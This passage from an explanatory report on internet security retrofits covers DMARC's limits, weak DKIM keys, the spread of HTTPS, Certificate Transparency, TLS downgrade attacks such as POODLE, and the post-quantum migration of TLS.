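The US government had earlier set a much higher minimum. In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to publish a DMARC policy of at least "none" within 90 days and "reject" within a year. Google and Microsoft, by contrast, have set no date for moving beyond "none".

Homeland Security could require "reject" because it had authority over the agencies and could make them track down every system that sent mail in their name. A mailbox provider can only refuse mail. If Gmail refused mail from every bulk sender that didn't publish "reject", it would hurt its own users, who want their receipts and newsletters. It would also push email providers and universities into a policy that the 2026 standard advises against for them because their users post to mailing lists. The federal rule would suit a bank that sends only statements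 and alerts much better than it would suit a university, but the providers' rules set the same minimum for both.

### Fraud that passes the check

Even universal rejection would stop only forgeries of the exact domain. The owner of a lookalike domain such as paypa1.com can publish valid records for it and pass every test. The 2026 standard excludes lookalike names from its scope.

DMARC also doesn't check the display name, the free text that mail programs show beside or instead of the address. A message from "Your Bank" at crook.example passes if crook.example is properly set up, and on a phone the reader may see only "Your Bank". DMARC doesn't check the part of the address before the @ sign either, so it can't show whether a message from a company's domain came from the director or from an intruder using a clerk's account.

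Herr and Levine warn that many domain owners weaken SPF by listing very large ranges of addresses in their records, a habit that developed because receivers used to enforce SPF laxly. If a range belongs to a hosting company, another of its customers may be able to send mail that passes as the owner's. Receivers get SPF lists, DKIM keys and DMARC policies from the DNS, so an attacker who can forge DNS answers can replace them unless DNSSEC protects the lookup.

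### Old DKIM keys

Most DKIM keys use RSA, so anyone who can factor the number in a domain's public key can forge the domain's signatures. In 2018, the IETF raised the minimum key length for DKIM to 1,024 bits and recommended 2,048.

Short keys stayed in use after that. *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack*, an article from the Dutch domain registry SIDN, describes a search by Andreas Wulf that found 476,617 DKIM records, of which 1,726 had keys below the minimum. Wulf then cracked a 512-bit key in less than four days, using free software on a cheap rented server.

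Keys of 1,024 bits meet the minimum but are now close to what people can factor. In September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a challenge number of 862 bits. The blog post *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking a key that long takes about as much work as trying every possible 74-bit key. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with help from the AI model Claude, as PostQuantum.com reported that month in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. By the usual formula for the best factoring method, a 1,024-bit number needs roughly thirty times as much work as an 896-bit one. Weis said that many organisations with data-centre fleets of graphics processors could now do it.

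Another result from that month does not apply to DKIM. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026) describes a method that forged 1,024-bit RSA signatures without finding the private key, using 1,380 processor-core-years of computing. The method works only on signatures that lack the standard padding, and DKIM signatures have it.

Factoring a key would still take a lot of computation, so a scammer would probably not do it to imitate a small shop, but a bank's key could be worth the effort. An attacker who had the bank's key could sign any message as bank.example, and the message would pass DMARC at every receiver even if the bank's policy was "reject".

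The owner can prevent this without waiting for anyone else. DKIM lets a domain publish several keys at once under different labels, so the bank, or the company that sends its mail, can add a 2,048-bit key, start signing with it and then remove the old one. Receivers already accept the longer keys. Whoever publishes the new key does have to split it in two, because a single DNS text string holds at most 255 characters. Receivers could force the change by ignoring 1,024-bit signatures, but genuine mail that relied on those signatures would also fail until the senders replaced their keys.

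## HTTPS: how the web became encrypted

The share of pages opened in Chrome over encrypted connections rose from between 30% and 45% in 2015 to between 95% and 99% by about 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), an announcement by Chrome's security team. None of the retrofits to routing, naming or email has spread as far. HTTPS had the advantage that browsers have checked certificates since the mid-1990s, so a site owner who installed one protected visitors the same day, without waiting for anyone else to act.

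### How a browser opens an HTTPS page

HTTPS is ordinary HTTP sent over a connection that TLS encrypts. Suppose a customer in a café opens https://bank.example. Her browser and the bank's server have to agree on a secret key over the café's network, where others may be listening.

They can do this with a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. The browser picks a secret number, 7, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The server picks 3 and, by the same steps, sends 10. The browser then raises the server's 10 to the power of 7, and the server raises the browser's 17 to the power of 3. Both divide by 23 and get a remainder of 14, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper has seen 17 and 10 but neither secret number. He could find numbers this small by trial and error, but no ordinary computer can find numbers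 as large as the ones browsers use.

Key exchange alone doesn't establish whose server the browser is connected to. Someone who controls the café's router could do one exchange with the browser and another with the bank, and read everything while relaying it. So the server also signs the exchange and sends its certificate. The browser checks the signature, and checks that the certificate names bank.example, has not expired, and leads back to an authority on its list. If a check fails, the browser shows a full-page warning instead of the bank's site. Apple, Google and Mozilla have slightly different lists of authorities, according to Increment, a magazine for software engineers.

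Most certificates prove only that the applicant controlled the domain name when the authority checked, so a lookalike domain can get one too. In July 2021, Panditrao, O'Brien and Stark of the Chrome team reported that users often took the padlock icon, which browsers then showed for HTTPS, as a sign that a site was trustworthy, and that only 11% of participants in a study could correctly say what it meant.

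### Keeping a visitor on plain HTTP

HTTPS protects a visitor only if the browser uses it. For most of the web's history, when a user typed just "bank.example", the browser tried HTTP first, and the bank's server redirected it to the HTTPS address. An attacker who controls a café's router can intercept that first request. He opens his own HTTPS connection to the bank, changes every "https" link in the bank's pages to "http", and passes the pages to the customer over HTTP. The bank's server receives a normal encrypted connection. The customer sees the bank's real pages and gets no certificate warning, because her browser never opened an HTTPS connection. When she submits her password, the attacker can read it. In 2009 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike released sslstrip, a tool that automates this downgrade attack.

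HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a 2012 standard, lets a site prevent this attack. During an HTTPS visit, the server sends a header telling the browser to use only HTTPS for that domain for a set time, often a year. During that time, the browser changes any "http" address on the site to "https" before it sends anything, so the attacker has no unencrypted request to intercept. If the attacker blocks the HTTPS connection, Chrome shows an error instead of falling back to HTTP, according to *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning*, a guide from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

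The browser has to receive the instruction once before it can follow it, so an attacker can still intercept a first visit. Browser makers therefore build in a list of domains whose owners have asked for HTTPS even on the first visit. HSTS also makes mistakes more disruptive, because it fails closed. If the bank lets its certificate expire, the browser doesn't offer customers the usual button for continuing past the warning.

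### Twenty years of payments and logins

In 1995 Netscape, which then made the leading browser, released the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), the predecessor of TLS. The company wanted people to feel safe sending card numbers to online shops. For the next two decades, most sites used encryption only for payment and login pages, if they used it at all.

Encrypting only the login page left the rest of the visit exposed. After a user logs in, the browser identifies her by sending a short code, called a cookie, with each request. Anyone who copied the cookie from an unencrypted request could use her account without knowing the password. In October 2010, a free browser add-on called Firesheep let people do this with two clicks on any open wireless network.

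Site owners still had reasons to delay switching to HTTPS. In the master's thesis *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, Aertsen (2016) blames technical complexity and adverse economic incentives. Certificate authorities charged for certificates, and Scott Helme, a security researcher, wrote in 2016 that many hosting providers sold HTTPS as a "premium" extra. Browsers also block or flag "mixed content" (parts of an HTTPS page that arrive over HTTP), so a news site could not easily switch until its advertising suppliers did. Helme thought this was probably one of the biggest obstacles.

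On cheap shared hosting, each HTTPS site originally needed its own IP address, because the server had to present its certificate before the browser had sent the site's name. A 2003 extension to TLS solved this by having the browser send the name at the start of the connection. But Internet Explorer on Windows XP never supported the extension, so its users would have seen a certificate error on any site that relied on it. By 2015 few enough people used Windows XP that most site owners could ignore the problem.

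Several other things changed within four years.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google's search engine begins to rank HTTPS pages slightly higher |
| September 2014 | Cloudflare, which relays traffic for websites, gives all its customers HTTPS free of charge |
| June 2015 | The White House tells federal agencies to move all public websites to HTTPS by the end of 2016 |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public with free, automatic certificates |
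| April 2016 | WordPress.com turns on HTTPS for every custom domain it hosts |
| January 2017 | Chrome labels HTTP pages "Not secure" if they ask for passwords or card numbers |
| July 2018 | Chrome labels all HTTP pages "Not secure" |

### Free certificates that renew themselves

To install a certificate by hand, a site owner had to create a key pair, send a request to an authority, prove control of the domain, copy the resulting files to the server, edit its configuration, and repeat the process before the certificate expired. Krombholz and colleagues (2017) watched 28 technically knowledgeable people set up HTTPS on a web server for *"I Have No Idea What I'm Doing"*. Many produced weak configurations, and the researchers concluded that the process was far too complex even for people who knew the field.

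Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, replaced these steps with a protocol called ACME. A program on the web server requests a certificate for a domain such as example.com. Let's Encrypt replies with a random code, which the program has to place at a particular address on the site or in the domain's DNS records. If Let's Encrypt finds the code there, it issues the certificate. Sophos, a security company, points out that the certificates last only 90 days, which would be a nuisance for someone renewing by hand but makes little difference to a program.

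*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), an account by the people who built the service, explains that automation reduces work and the risk of configuration errors. Makers of web server software and large hosting platforms built it into their products. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued more than 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names. The paper also reports that the service had more valid certificates in use than all other browser-trusted authorities combined.

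Schneier's *Let's Encrypt Is Making Web Encryption Easier* quotes a study that found price and labour both held owners back. Labour may have mattered more, because StartCom, an Israeli authority, had given away basic certificates for years before 2015, but owners had to request and install them by hand, and no comparable boom followed.

### Warnings, rankings and orders

Chrome's "Not secure" label gave site owners a reason to use the free certificates. A shop owner might lose sales if visitors saw the label on the site's front page, and could remove it without help in an afternoon. Chrome first labeled the HTTP pages where interception would do the most harm, then extended the label to all other HTTP pages eighteen months later, when fewer sites still used HTTP.

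Browser makers also restricted new features to HTTPS. Pages loaded over HTTP could no longer ask Chrome for the user's location, and they could not work offline or send notifications. The major browsers supported HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP, only over encrypted connections. The search ranking bonus was a weaker incentive than these restrictions. Google said at the time that the bonus affected fewer than 1% of searches, although site owners who depended on search traffic may have taken the announcement as a sign that it would grow.

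Some site owners feared that switching to HTTPS would slow their sites and reduce their search traffic and advertising income. According to Justia, a legal information company, a speaker from the technology site CNET told Google's 2017 developer conference that CNET had seen improvements in all three after switching. Google chose the speakers, so it was unlikely to invite a site that had suffered from the change. *Inside "MOAR TLS"* (Schechter, 2017), a talk given at a security conference that January, describes Google's programme to persuade other companies to switch.

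The US federal order was the strictest of these measures, because agencies had to use HSTS as well as HTTPS. Like the later DMARC order, it came from a body with authority over the sites' owners. But federal sites account for a small part of what people read online, so the order can't have contributed much directly to the worldwide rise.

### Hosting companies that switched everyone

Many sites got HTTPS without their owners deciding to add it. When Cloudflare turned on HTTPS for its customers in September 2014, it said this would double the number of encrypted sites in a day, from about 2 million. It could do this because visitors' browsers connect to Cloudflare's machines, which pass requests on to the customer's server. The customer didn't have to install anything, but the connection between Cloudflare and the customer's server could remain unencrypted, and the visitor's browser couldn't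 detect that.

WordPress.com used certificates from Let's Encrypt when it switched to HTTPS in 2016. It hosted a great many customers' domains, so free certificates would have been of little use if its staff had to install each one. A web host that added HTTPS could advertise it to customers everywhere, whereas few hosts had a reason to add DNSSEC unless a registry paid them.

### Why nobody can divide the credit

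ISRG (2019), the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt, reported that the encrypted share of page loads worldwide rose from 39% to over 80% in the four years after it issued its first certificates. In the same period, Chrome introduced its warnings, hosting companies switched their customers' sites to HTTPS, and federal agencies switched their own. At least one of these changes affected every large part of the web, so researchers have no unaffected group of sites for comparison.

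The causes also depended on each other. WordPress.com might not have switched without Let's Encrypt. Chrome could hardly have labelled every HTTP page in 2014, when most site owners would have had to pay to remove the label. Let's Encrypt probably had more applicants because of the warnings. Even with perfect data, there might be no correct figure for how many percentage points each cause contributed.

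Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) examined the million most popular sites as of August 2017. Most page visits already used HTTPS, but only a minority of sites supported it, because web traffic is concentrated on the most popular sites and those had switched first. Felt, Barnes and colleagues, in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, therefore collected data from users' browsers as well as scanning servers.

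Large companies could afford certificates and engineers without Let's Encrypt. According to PortSwigger's *New browser feature will enforce connections over the encrypted web protocol*, half of the traffic across Google was encrypted at the start of 2014, nearly two years before Let's Encrypt opened. Helme noted that YouTube had reached 97% by 2016. When one company of this size adopts HTTPS, the encrypted share of page visits rises more than when thousands of small sites do. Let's Encrypt and the hosting companies therefore probably explain more of the rise in the number of encrypted sites than of the rise in encrypted visits.

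### DigiNotar and the public logs

Every authority on a browser's list can issue a certificate for any domain name, so a break-in at one authority endangers every site. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue hundreds of false certificates. Someone then used one of them to impersonate Google's sites to about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that July but did not disclose it. The break-in became public in late August because Chrome had a built-in list of the keys Google's sites used, and warned a Gmail user in Iran that the certificate didn't match the list. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and the company went bankrupt in September.

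A less prominent site would have had no such list in the browser, and its owner might never have learned of a false certificate, because only the victims receive it. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed and the IETF published in 2013, makes certificates public. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to several logs that anyone can read. Each log returns a signed receipt, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry, and the authority attaches the receipts to the certificate. The browser rejects certificates that come without receipts. The owner of bank.example, or a service working for it, can watch the logs for certificates that the bank never requested.

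The design also guards against a dishonest log operator. The operator hashes the log's entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, and signs it. If the operator later removes or alters an entry, the final hash changes. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a million entries, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes.

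*Mission Accomplished* (Gasser, Scheitle and colleagues, 2017) lists Certificate Transparency among several features prompted by breaches at certificate authorities. Another, key pinning, let site owners tell browsers which keys to accept for their domains in future, much as Chrome had already limited the keys it accepted for Google. An owner who lost those keys could lock visitors out of the site for months. Few sites used pinning, and Chrome's developers announced in 2017 that they would remove it.

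Certificate Transparency spread because browser makers made it compulsory. Chrome required receipts in 2015 for the most expensive type of certificate, and then for every certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Apple followed later in 2018 and Firefox in 2025. Most website owners didn't have to do anything, because the certificate authorities did the work. There were relatively few authorities, and they would have had nothing to sell if Chrome rejected their certificates.

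The logs reveal a false certificate but do not stop an authority from issuing it. The Softaculous attacker got his certificate from Let's Encrypt, which logs everything it issues, so the company could have found the entry if it had been monitoring the logs. Browser makers must also be able to withdraw trust quickly, as they did in October 2026. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes how the Indian authority eMudhra had generated eight signing keys with too little randomness, so outsiders could work out the keys and forge a certificate for any website. A researcher reported the problem on 17 October, after proving it by signing a message with all eight keys.

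Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026). Other software was slower, because many programs that check certificates can receive such blocks only through a software update. On Apple's computers, for example, the operating system blocked the keys, but the built-in command-line tool curl still accepted them because it used a separate file of trusted authorities.

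Browser makers can use the same power to set technical rules. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome intends to stop trusting authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a common type, from 15 March 2027, as part of a move to cryptography that quantum computers can't break. Site owners have 102 days to replace any certificate that depends on such a key, or Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. A site with automatic 90-day certificates will renew at least once in that time anyway, so its owner may not notice the deadline if the authority changes keys promptly.

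### Why the last few per cent matter

The rise in encrypted page visits slowed sharply after about 2020. 9to5Google (2023) quoted Google as saying that 5% to 10% of traffic had remained on HTTP, so the exact level is uncertain. A 95% share is less safe than it sounds, because even someone who uses HTTPS for 98 of the 100 pages they open in a day still makes two requests that an attacker on the network can alter.

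Thompson and colleagues explain that a single HTTP request is enough for an attacker, who can answer it with a page of his own. That page might imitate a login form or exploit a flaw in the browser. The attack works even if the user's bank and email provider use HTTPS, because the attacker doesn't need to touch those connections. Software for hijacking requests is easy to get, and attackers have used it to break into particular people's devices.

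Users often can't see the request that puts them at risk. Many of the remaining HTTP addresses only redirect the browser to an HTTPS page, so the connection looks secure by the time anything appears on screen. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason the "Not secure" label was too weak. People also overlook the label, and it appears only after the browser has sent the user's data.

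### Chrome asks before using HTTP

Chrome's developers took five years to go from an optional warning to one that everyone gets. In 2021 Panditrao and colleagues announced a setting that would try HTTPS for every page and show a full-page warning if the site didn't support it. They said they would explore making it the default. Thompson's *Intent to Ship* (May 2023) proposed a milder change for all users, in which Chrome would try HTTPS first but quickly fall back to HTTP if that failed. This defeats an attacker who only listens, but one who can block the HTTPS attempt can still force the fallback.

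That August, Google put off the default warning, saying "the web isn't quite ready". It turned the warning on for people in its Advanced Protection Program, which is for users at high risk of attack, and left everyone else with the fallback.

In October 2025 Thompson and colleagues scheduled the warning to become the default in Chrome 154, due a year later. Before that, in April 2026, it was due to reach more than a billion users who had chosen Chrome's Enhanced Safe Browsing. In tests on a small percentage of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. Thompson and colleagues had also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP visits. Many of these companies could switch to HTTPS fairly easily but had never given it any attention, often because their HTTP addresses only redirected visitors.

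Google turned on the warning for HTTP connections by default on schedule. Chrome 154 came out with it on 22 September 2026, as the Japanese software site 窓の杜 reported in *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026). On 21 October, DeBlasio and colleagues confirmed that Google had extended the warning to all users.

The warning can appear even when the page itself is secure. In Chromium's example, a site is at https://www.example.com, but its server doesn't support HTTPS for the shorter name, example.com. A visitor who types example.com gets the warning because Chrome would have to use HTTP for the redirect. The owner can fix this by adding HTTPS for that name.

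A user who clicks "Continue to site" gets the page over HTTP. Chrome remembers the choice for 15 days and renews it at each visit, so someone who regularly uses an HTTP site may see the warning only once. This reduces the number of warnings, but it also lets an attacker tamper with later visits to that site without triggering another warning.

Early figures suggest that the warning will annoy few people. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Google data showing that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. If Google had introduced the warning in 2015, when more than half of page visits used HTTP, most users would have seen it constantly and learned to click through it, or switched browsers.

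Safari, Firefox and Edge also try HTTPS first, but they warn about HTTP only if the user turns on a setting. Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025) suggested that Chrome could influence other browsers built on the same code because of its size.

The new default doesn't cover private sites, such as a company's internal pages or a home router's settings page. These sites are the largest remaining source of HTTP visits. When Thompson and colleagues excluded them, the HTTPS share rose from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux, and from 95% to 98% on Windows. The risk is lower on private sites because an attacker has to be on the same local network to tamper with a page. Their owners also can't simply get a certificate. For example, millions of home routers use the address 192.168.0.1, so a certificate authority can't verify that any one person controls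 it.

Private sites have even kept some public sites on HTTP. A manufacturer's public website may need to send settings to a device in the customer's home that accepts only HTTP. If the website used HTTPS, the browser would block those requests as mixed content, so some manufacturers left the whole site unencrypted. Chrome now lets an HTTPS site contact such a device if the user gives permission, so the manufacturer can encrypt the public site without replacing devices already in people's homes.

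## Replacing old versions of TLS

Engineers still have to replace TLS when researchers find flaws in it, even though nearly every web page uses HTTPS. A domain owner can replace an old DKIM key without anyone else's help, but a new version of TLS works only if the browser and the server both support it and the equipment between them lets its messages through.

| Version | Published | Number in its messages | When the main browsers dropped it |
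|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 | 3.0 | 2014–2015 |
| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | 3.1 | 2020 |
| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | 3.2 | 2020 |
| TLS 1.2 | 2008 | 3.3 | Still accepted |
| TLS 1.3 | 2018 | 3.4 | Current version |

### Agreeing on a version

A browser opens a connection by sending the number of the newest TLS version it supports, and the server replies with the newest version that both support. If a browser sends 3.3, the number for TLS 1.2, to a server that has only TLS 1.0, the server should reply with 3.1, the number for TLS 1.0, and they use that version. The rule also allows for versions that don't exist yet, since a TLS 1.2 server that receives 3.8 should reply with 3.3.

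Some servers didn't follow the rule. When browser makers introduced TLS 1.2, they found TLS 1.0 servers that dropped any connection with an unfamiliar version number. Sullivan's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* explains that the browser makers could let those sites break, wait for their owners to fix them, or have the browser try again with an older version. There were too many faulty servers to let the sites break, and a year of waiting hadn't helped, so most browsers retried with TLS 1.1, then TLS 1.0, then SSL 3.0.

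This made a downgrade attack easy. TLS protects the negotiation against tampering, so an attacker can't just change 3.3 to 3.0 in transit. But someone who controls a café's router can block the browser's first three attempts. The browser can't distinguish this from a faulty server, so it then requests SSL 3.0 itself.

### POODLE

For a while the retries seemed harmless, because nobody had published a severe attack on SSL 3.0. Then in October 2014 three Google researchers, Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, disclosed one in *This POODLE Bites*. They named it POODLE, short for "Padding Oracle On Downgraded Legacy Encryption".

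SSL 3.0 can encrypt data in blocks of fixed size, filling the last block with padding. The server checks only the final byte of the padding, which gives the padding's length. An attacker can use a script on another web page to make a victim's browser send many requests to a bank, each sized so that the last block is all padding. In each request, the attacker replaces that block with a copy of an encrypted block containing part of the login cookie. The server accepts about one in 256 of the altered requests, and each acceptance lets the attacker work out one byte of the cookie.

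Very few connections normally used SSL 3.0 by then, but most browsers and servers still supported it for compatibility, so the retries exposed most of the web.

Möller and Adam Langley, also of Google, had proposed a partial remedy a few months earlier. When a browser retries with an older version, it signals this to the server, which ends the connection if it supports a newer version. This helps only if both the browser and the server have the update, so browser makers also removed SSL 3.0, which broke only the few sites that supported nothing newer. Firefox stopped retrying with older versions in 2015 and Chrome in 2016, after most owners of faulty servers had fixed them.

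### Why TLS 1.3 failed in trials

The designers of TLS 1.3 assumed that the remaining servers could now handle a new version number. But when researchers sent 3.4 to servers across the internet, more than 3% of servers in many of the scans disconnected instead of answering 3.3. Browser makers didn't want to bring back the retries that had made POODLE possible, so in 2016 the designers accepted a proposal by David Benjamin of Google. The browser sends the old number, 3.3, and lists the versions it supports in an extension, an optional field that older servers ignore.

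That solved the problem with servers, but not with middleboxes, which are firewalls and other equipment that inspect traffic between browser and server. In February 2017 Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some of their users. Some of these users could reach every site with TLS 1.2 but none with TLS 1.3.

| Trial | Successful connections with TLS 1.2 | Successful connections with TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
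| Firefox to Cloudflare, early 2017 design | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Chrome to Gmail, early 2017 design | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Firefox, revised design | 98.42% | 98.37% |
| Chrome, revised design | 98.6% | 98.8% |

About 2% of connections fail even with the established version, so the difference between the columns matters more than the totals. In the first trials, that difference was 1.7 percentage points for Firefox and 6 for Chrome. In October, *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* (Rescorla, 2017) reported smaller differences of about 1.5% for Firefox and 3.4% for Chrome, and almost none for Facebook. The companies had tested different groups of users in different ways. Even at the lower browser rates, making TLS 1.3 the default would have cut off a great many people.

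### Making the new version look like the old one

Kyle Nekritz of Facebook suggested disguising TLS 1.3 as TLS 1.2. Google's engineers tried several variants in Chrome over some months, and Facebook ran similar experiments. The two teams settled on the same changes.

| Part of the opening messages | Early 2017 design | Published standard |
|---|---|---|
| Browser's version number | 3.3, with the real versions in an extension | The same |
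| Server's version number | 3.4 | 3.3, with the real version in an extension |
| Session ID | Missing from the server's reply | Browser sends a meaningless value and the server copies it back |
| Compression field | Missing from the server's reply | Present, but set to "none" |
| ChangeCipherSpec, which used to announce that encryption was starting | Removed | Sent, but the receiver ignores it |

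The session ID does the most to make TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2. In TLS 1.2, a returning browser can send the ID of its last session. If the server repeats the ID, they resume that session and the server doesn't send its certificate again. TLS 1.3 always encrypts the certificate, so a middlebox never sees one. But because the server copies the ID the browser sends, each new connection looks like a resumed TLS 1.2 session, in which a middlebox wouldn't see a certificate either.

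With these changes, TLS 1.3 connected about as reliably as TLS 1.2. Chrome turned it on by default in version 65 and Firefox in version 60. Cloudflare reported that TLS 1.3's share of connections to its sites rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to 5–6% in May 2018. The IETF published the standard that August. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 93.9% of Cloudflare's web traffic by that quarter used TLS 1.3 or QUIC, a newer transport protocol with TLS 1.3 built in.

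The standard also includes a better defence against downgrades. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but agrees to an older version must put a fixed marker in the random number it sends. If a browser that supports TLS 1.3 finds the marker, someone has interfered with the connection, and the browser ends it.

### GREASE and the extension points nobody used

The people who wrote the faulty software had no easy way to notice their mistakes. A server that mishandles unfamiliar version numbers works normally until someone sends it one, which may be years after its owner installed it. Engineers call the result ossification. The protocol's specification still allows changes, but making them breaks connections because so much installed software can't handle them.

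*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020), published by the IETF, describes a way to expose such mistakes early. The standard reserves a set of values that will never have a meaning. A browser adds one at random to the lists it sends, so a browser with three encryption methods might offer four, one of them a dummy. A correct server ignores the dummy, but a faulty one fails immediately, so its programmers can fix it before selling it.

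GREASE can't find every fault. In December 2017 Benjamin reported that some printers rejected TLS 1.3 because it used extension number 40 for its key exchange, and the printers' software, RSA's BSAFE library, already used that number for an experiment. The designers had to change the number. The printers might well have ignored the random dummy values that GREASE sends.

*Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021), an Internet Architecture Board document, applies the same reasoning to protocols generally. It argues that an extension mechanism needs regular use as well as good design, because unused mechanisms fail most often. Engineers can add new email headers without trouble because every mail program has to process headers to deliver anything, and it constantly meets new ones. By contrast, the TLS extension in which a browser names the site it wants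 could in theory carry several types of name, but only domain names ever came into use. So much software now assumes a domain name that engineers have given up on adding other types.

An unused mechanism can also lead later designers to work around it. New types of DNS record once took years to become usable, so SPF's designers put its list of mail servers in an existing general-purpose text record.

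Thomson and Pauly consider GREASE a limited substitute for real use, since it exercises only a small part of an extension mechanism. It can't test the original version rule at all, because if a browser announced a false higher version, a server might accept it.

Engineers can sometimes restore a mechanism that has stopped working, but doing so is difficult and disruptive. Many DNS servers mishandled EDNS, an extension that DNSSEC needs, and resolvers worked around this by retrying queries without it. In 2019 the makers of DNS software and large resolver operators removed the workaround on an agreed date, known as a flag day. A few servers, and the domain names that depended on them, became unreachable for most users. The flag day was practical because most servers already supported EDNS and a fairly small group controlled the workaround.

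### Switching off TLS 1.0 and 1.1

Old versions of TLS stay in use after new ones are released. Sullivan found that more than 10% of the sites in a regular survey still supported SSL 3.0 in late 2017, three years after the POODLE attack. TLS 1.0 relied on hash functions that researchers had already broken, but he wrote that about 10% of users would lose access if browsers turned it off.

The payment card industry set the first important deadline. In 2015 its standards council told merchants to stop relying on SSL and TLS 1.0 by June 2016, then postponed the date by two years because many merchants weren't ready. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in early 2020. Google reported that the two versions made up 0.5% of Chrome's HTTPS connections, and Mozilla reported about 1.2% for Firefox. These figures don't directly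 contradict Sullivan's because they count connections. Someone who visits one old site a month would lose access to it, but those visits barely affect the total.

By agreeing on a date, the browser makers removed the main risk of acting alone, which was that users would switch to a browser that still opened the sites they used. Mozilla disabled the old versions in March 2020, but turned them back on so that people could reach government sites with information about the pandemic. Google postponed its change. Both companies' browsers began showing a full-page warning that summer for sites that still relied on the old versions, and the IETF formally retired those versions in March 2021.

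### Post-quantum key exchange

Engineers are now replacing cryptographic algorithms in TLS because a large enough quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman key exchange and the signatures on today's certificates. No such computer is known to exist, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have one. Browser makers and hosting companies therefore changed the key exchange before the signatures.

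The usual replacement combines X25519, a modern form of Diffie–Hellman, with ML-KEM, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2024. An attacker has to break both. This caution has some basis, because researchers completely broke another new method, SIKE, in 2022. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE in a similar pairing in 2018.

GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of human connections to Cloudflare used post-quantum key exchange in December 2026. The share was 29% at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025). TechnologyChecker's figure, which includes bots, was 57.3% of requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32.0% a year earlier.

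Much of this growth required only software updates. The browser offers the new method, and if the server doesn't support it, the two use the old one, so either side can add the new method without waiting for the other. A few browser makers could turn it on for most users, and a hosting network such as Cloudflare could turn it on for all its customers at once, as Cloudflare did in 2022.

Old equipment still held the change back. ML-KEM adds about 1.2 kilobytes to the browser's first message, so the message no longer fits in a single packet. The TLS standard had always allowed longer messages, but browsers had almost never sent them, and some middleboxes and servers couldn't handle them. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) estimates that Chrome would have begun its rollout five years earlier without this problem. Google's engineers contacted the makers of the faulty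 products, and Chrome turned the method on by default for desktop computers in March 2024. Firefox followed that November and Apple's systems in autumn 2025.

The 73% applies only to the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often opens a second connection to the customer's own server, and in October 2025 only 3.7% of those servers supported the new method. Many different people run these servers, and each has to update separately. Cloudflare found that sending the larger message straight away would break 0.05% of these connections, so for most customers it first checks whether the server supports the method, which adds a round trip.

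### Why certificates are slower

Replacing certificates seemed less urgent, because an attacker can't use a quantum computer to impersonate a site in the past. It became more urgent in spring 2026, when Google announced a much faster quantum method for breaking elliptic-curve keys, and the company Oratomic estimated that one type of quantum computer would need only about 10,000 qubits to break a common type of these keys. Cloudflare (2026) responded in April by setting a 2029 deadline for full protection, including certificates. On 3 December it moved the deadline to 2027, citing research that AI had accelerated.

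The first obstacle is the size of post-quantum signatures and keys. Someone visiting Cloudflare's blog for the first time receives two public keys and five signatures, including those on receipts from two Certificate Transparency logs. With ML-DSA-44, the standard post-quantum method best suited to the web, a signature takes about 2,400 bytes and a key about 1,300. The total is nearly 15 kilobytes, whereas a typical set of certificates today is 3.2 kilobytes. Some browsers and middleboxes fail when the set exceeds 10 kilobytes, and Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) puts the share of connections affected at roughly 5%. Cloudflare estimated that even 9 extra kilobytes would make opening a connection about 15% slower, which exceeds Chrome's limit of 10%.

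Google, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt have therefore chosen a new format, the Merkle Tree Certificate, which uses the same kind of hash tree as Certificate Transparency. An authority puts a large batch of certificates in a tree and signs only the final hash, which browsers can download in advance. The site then sends a proof of under 800 bytes that its certificate is in the tree, plus one signature for the connection. A browser that hasn't downloaded the hash needs a longer version of the certificate that includes the large signatures.

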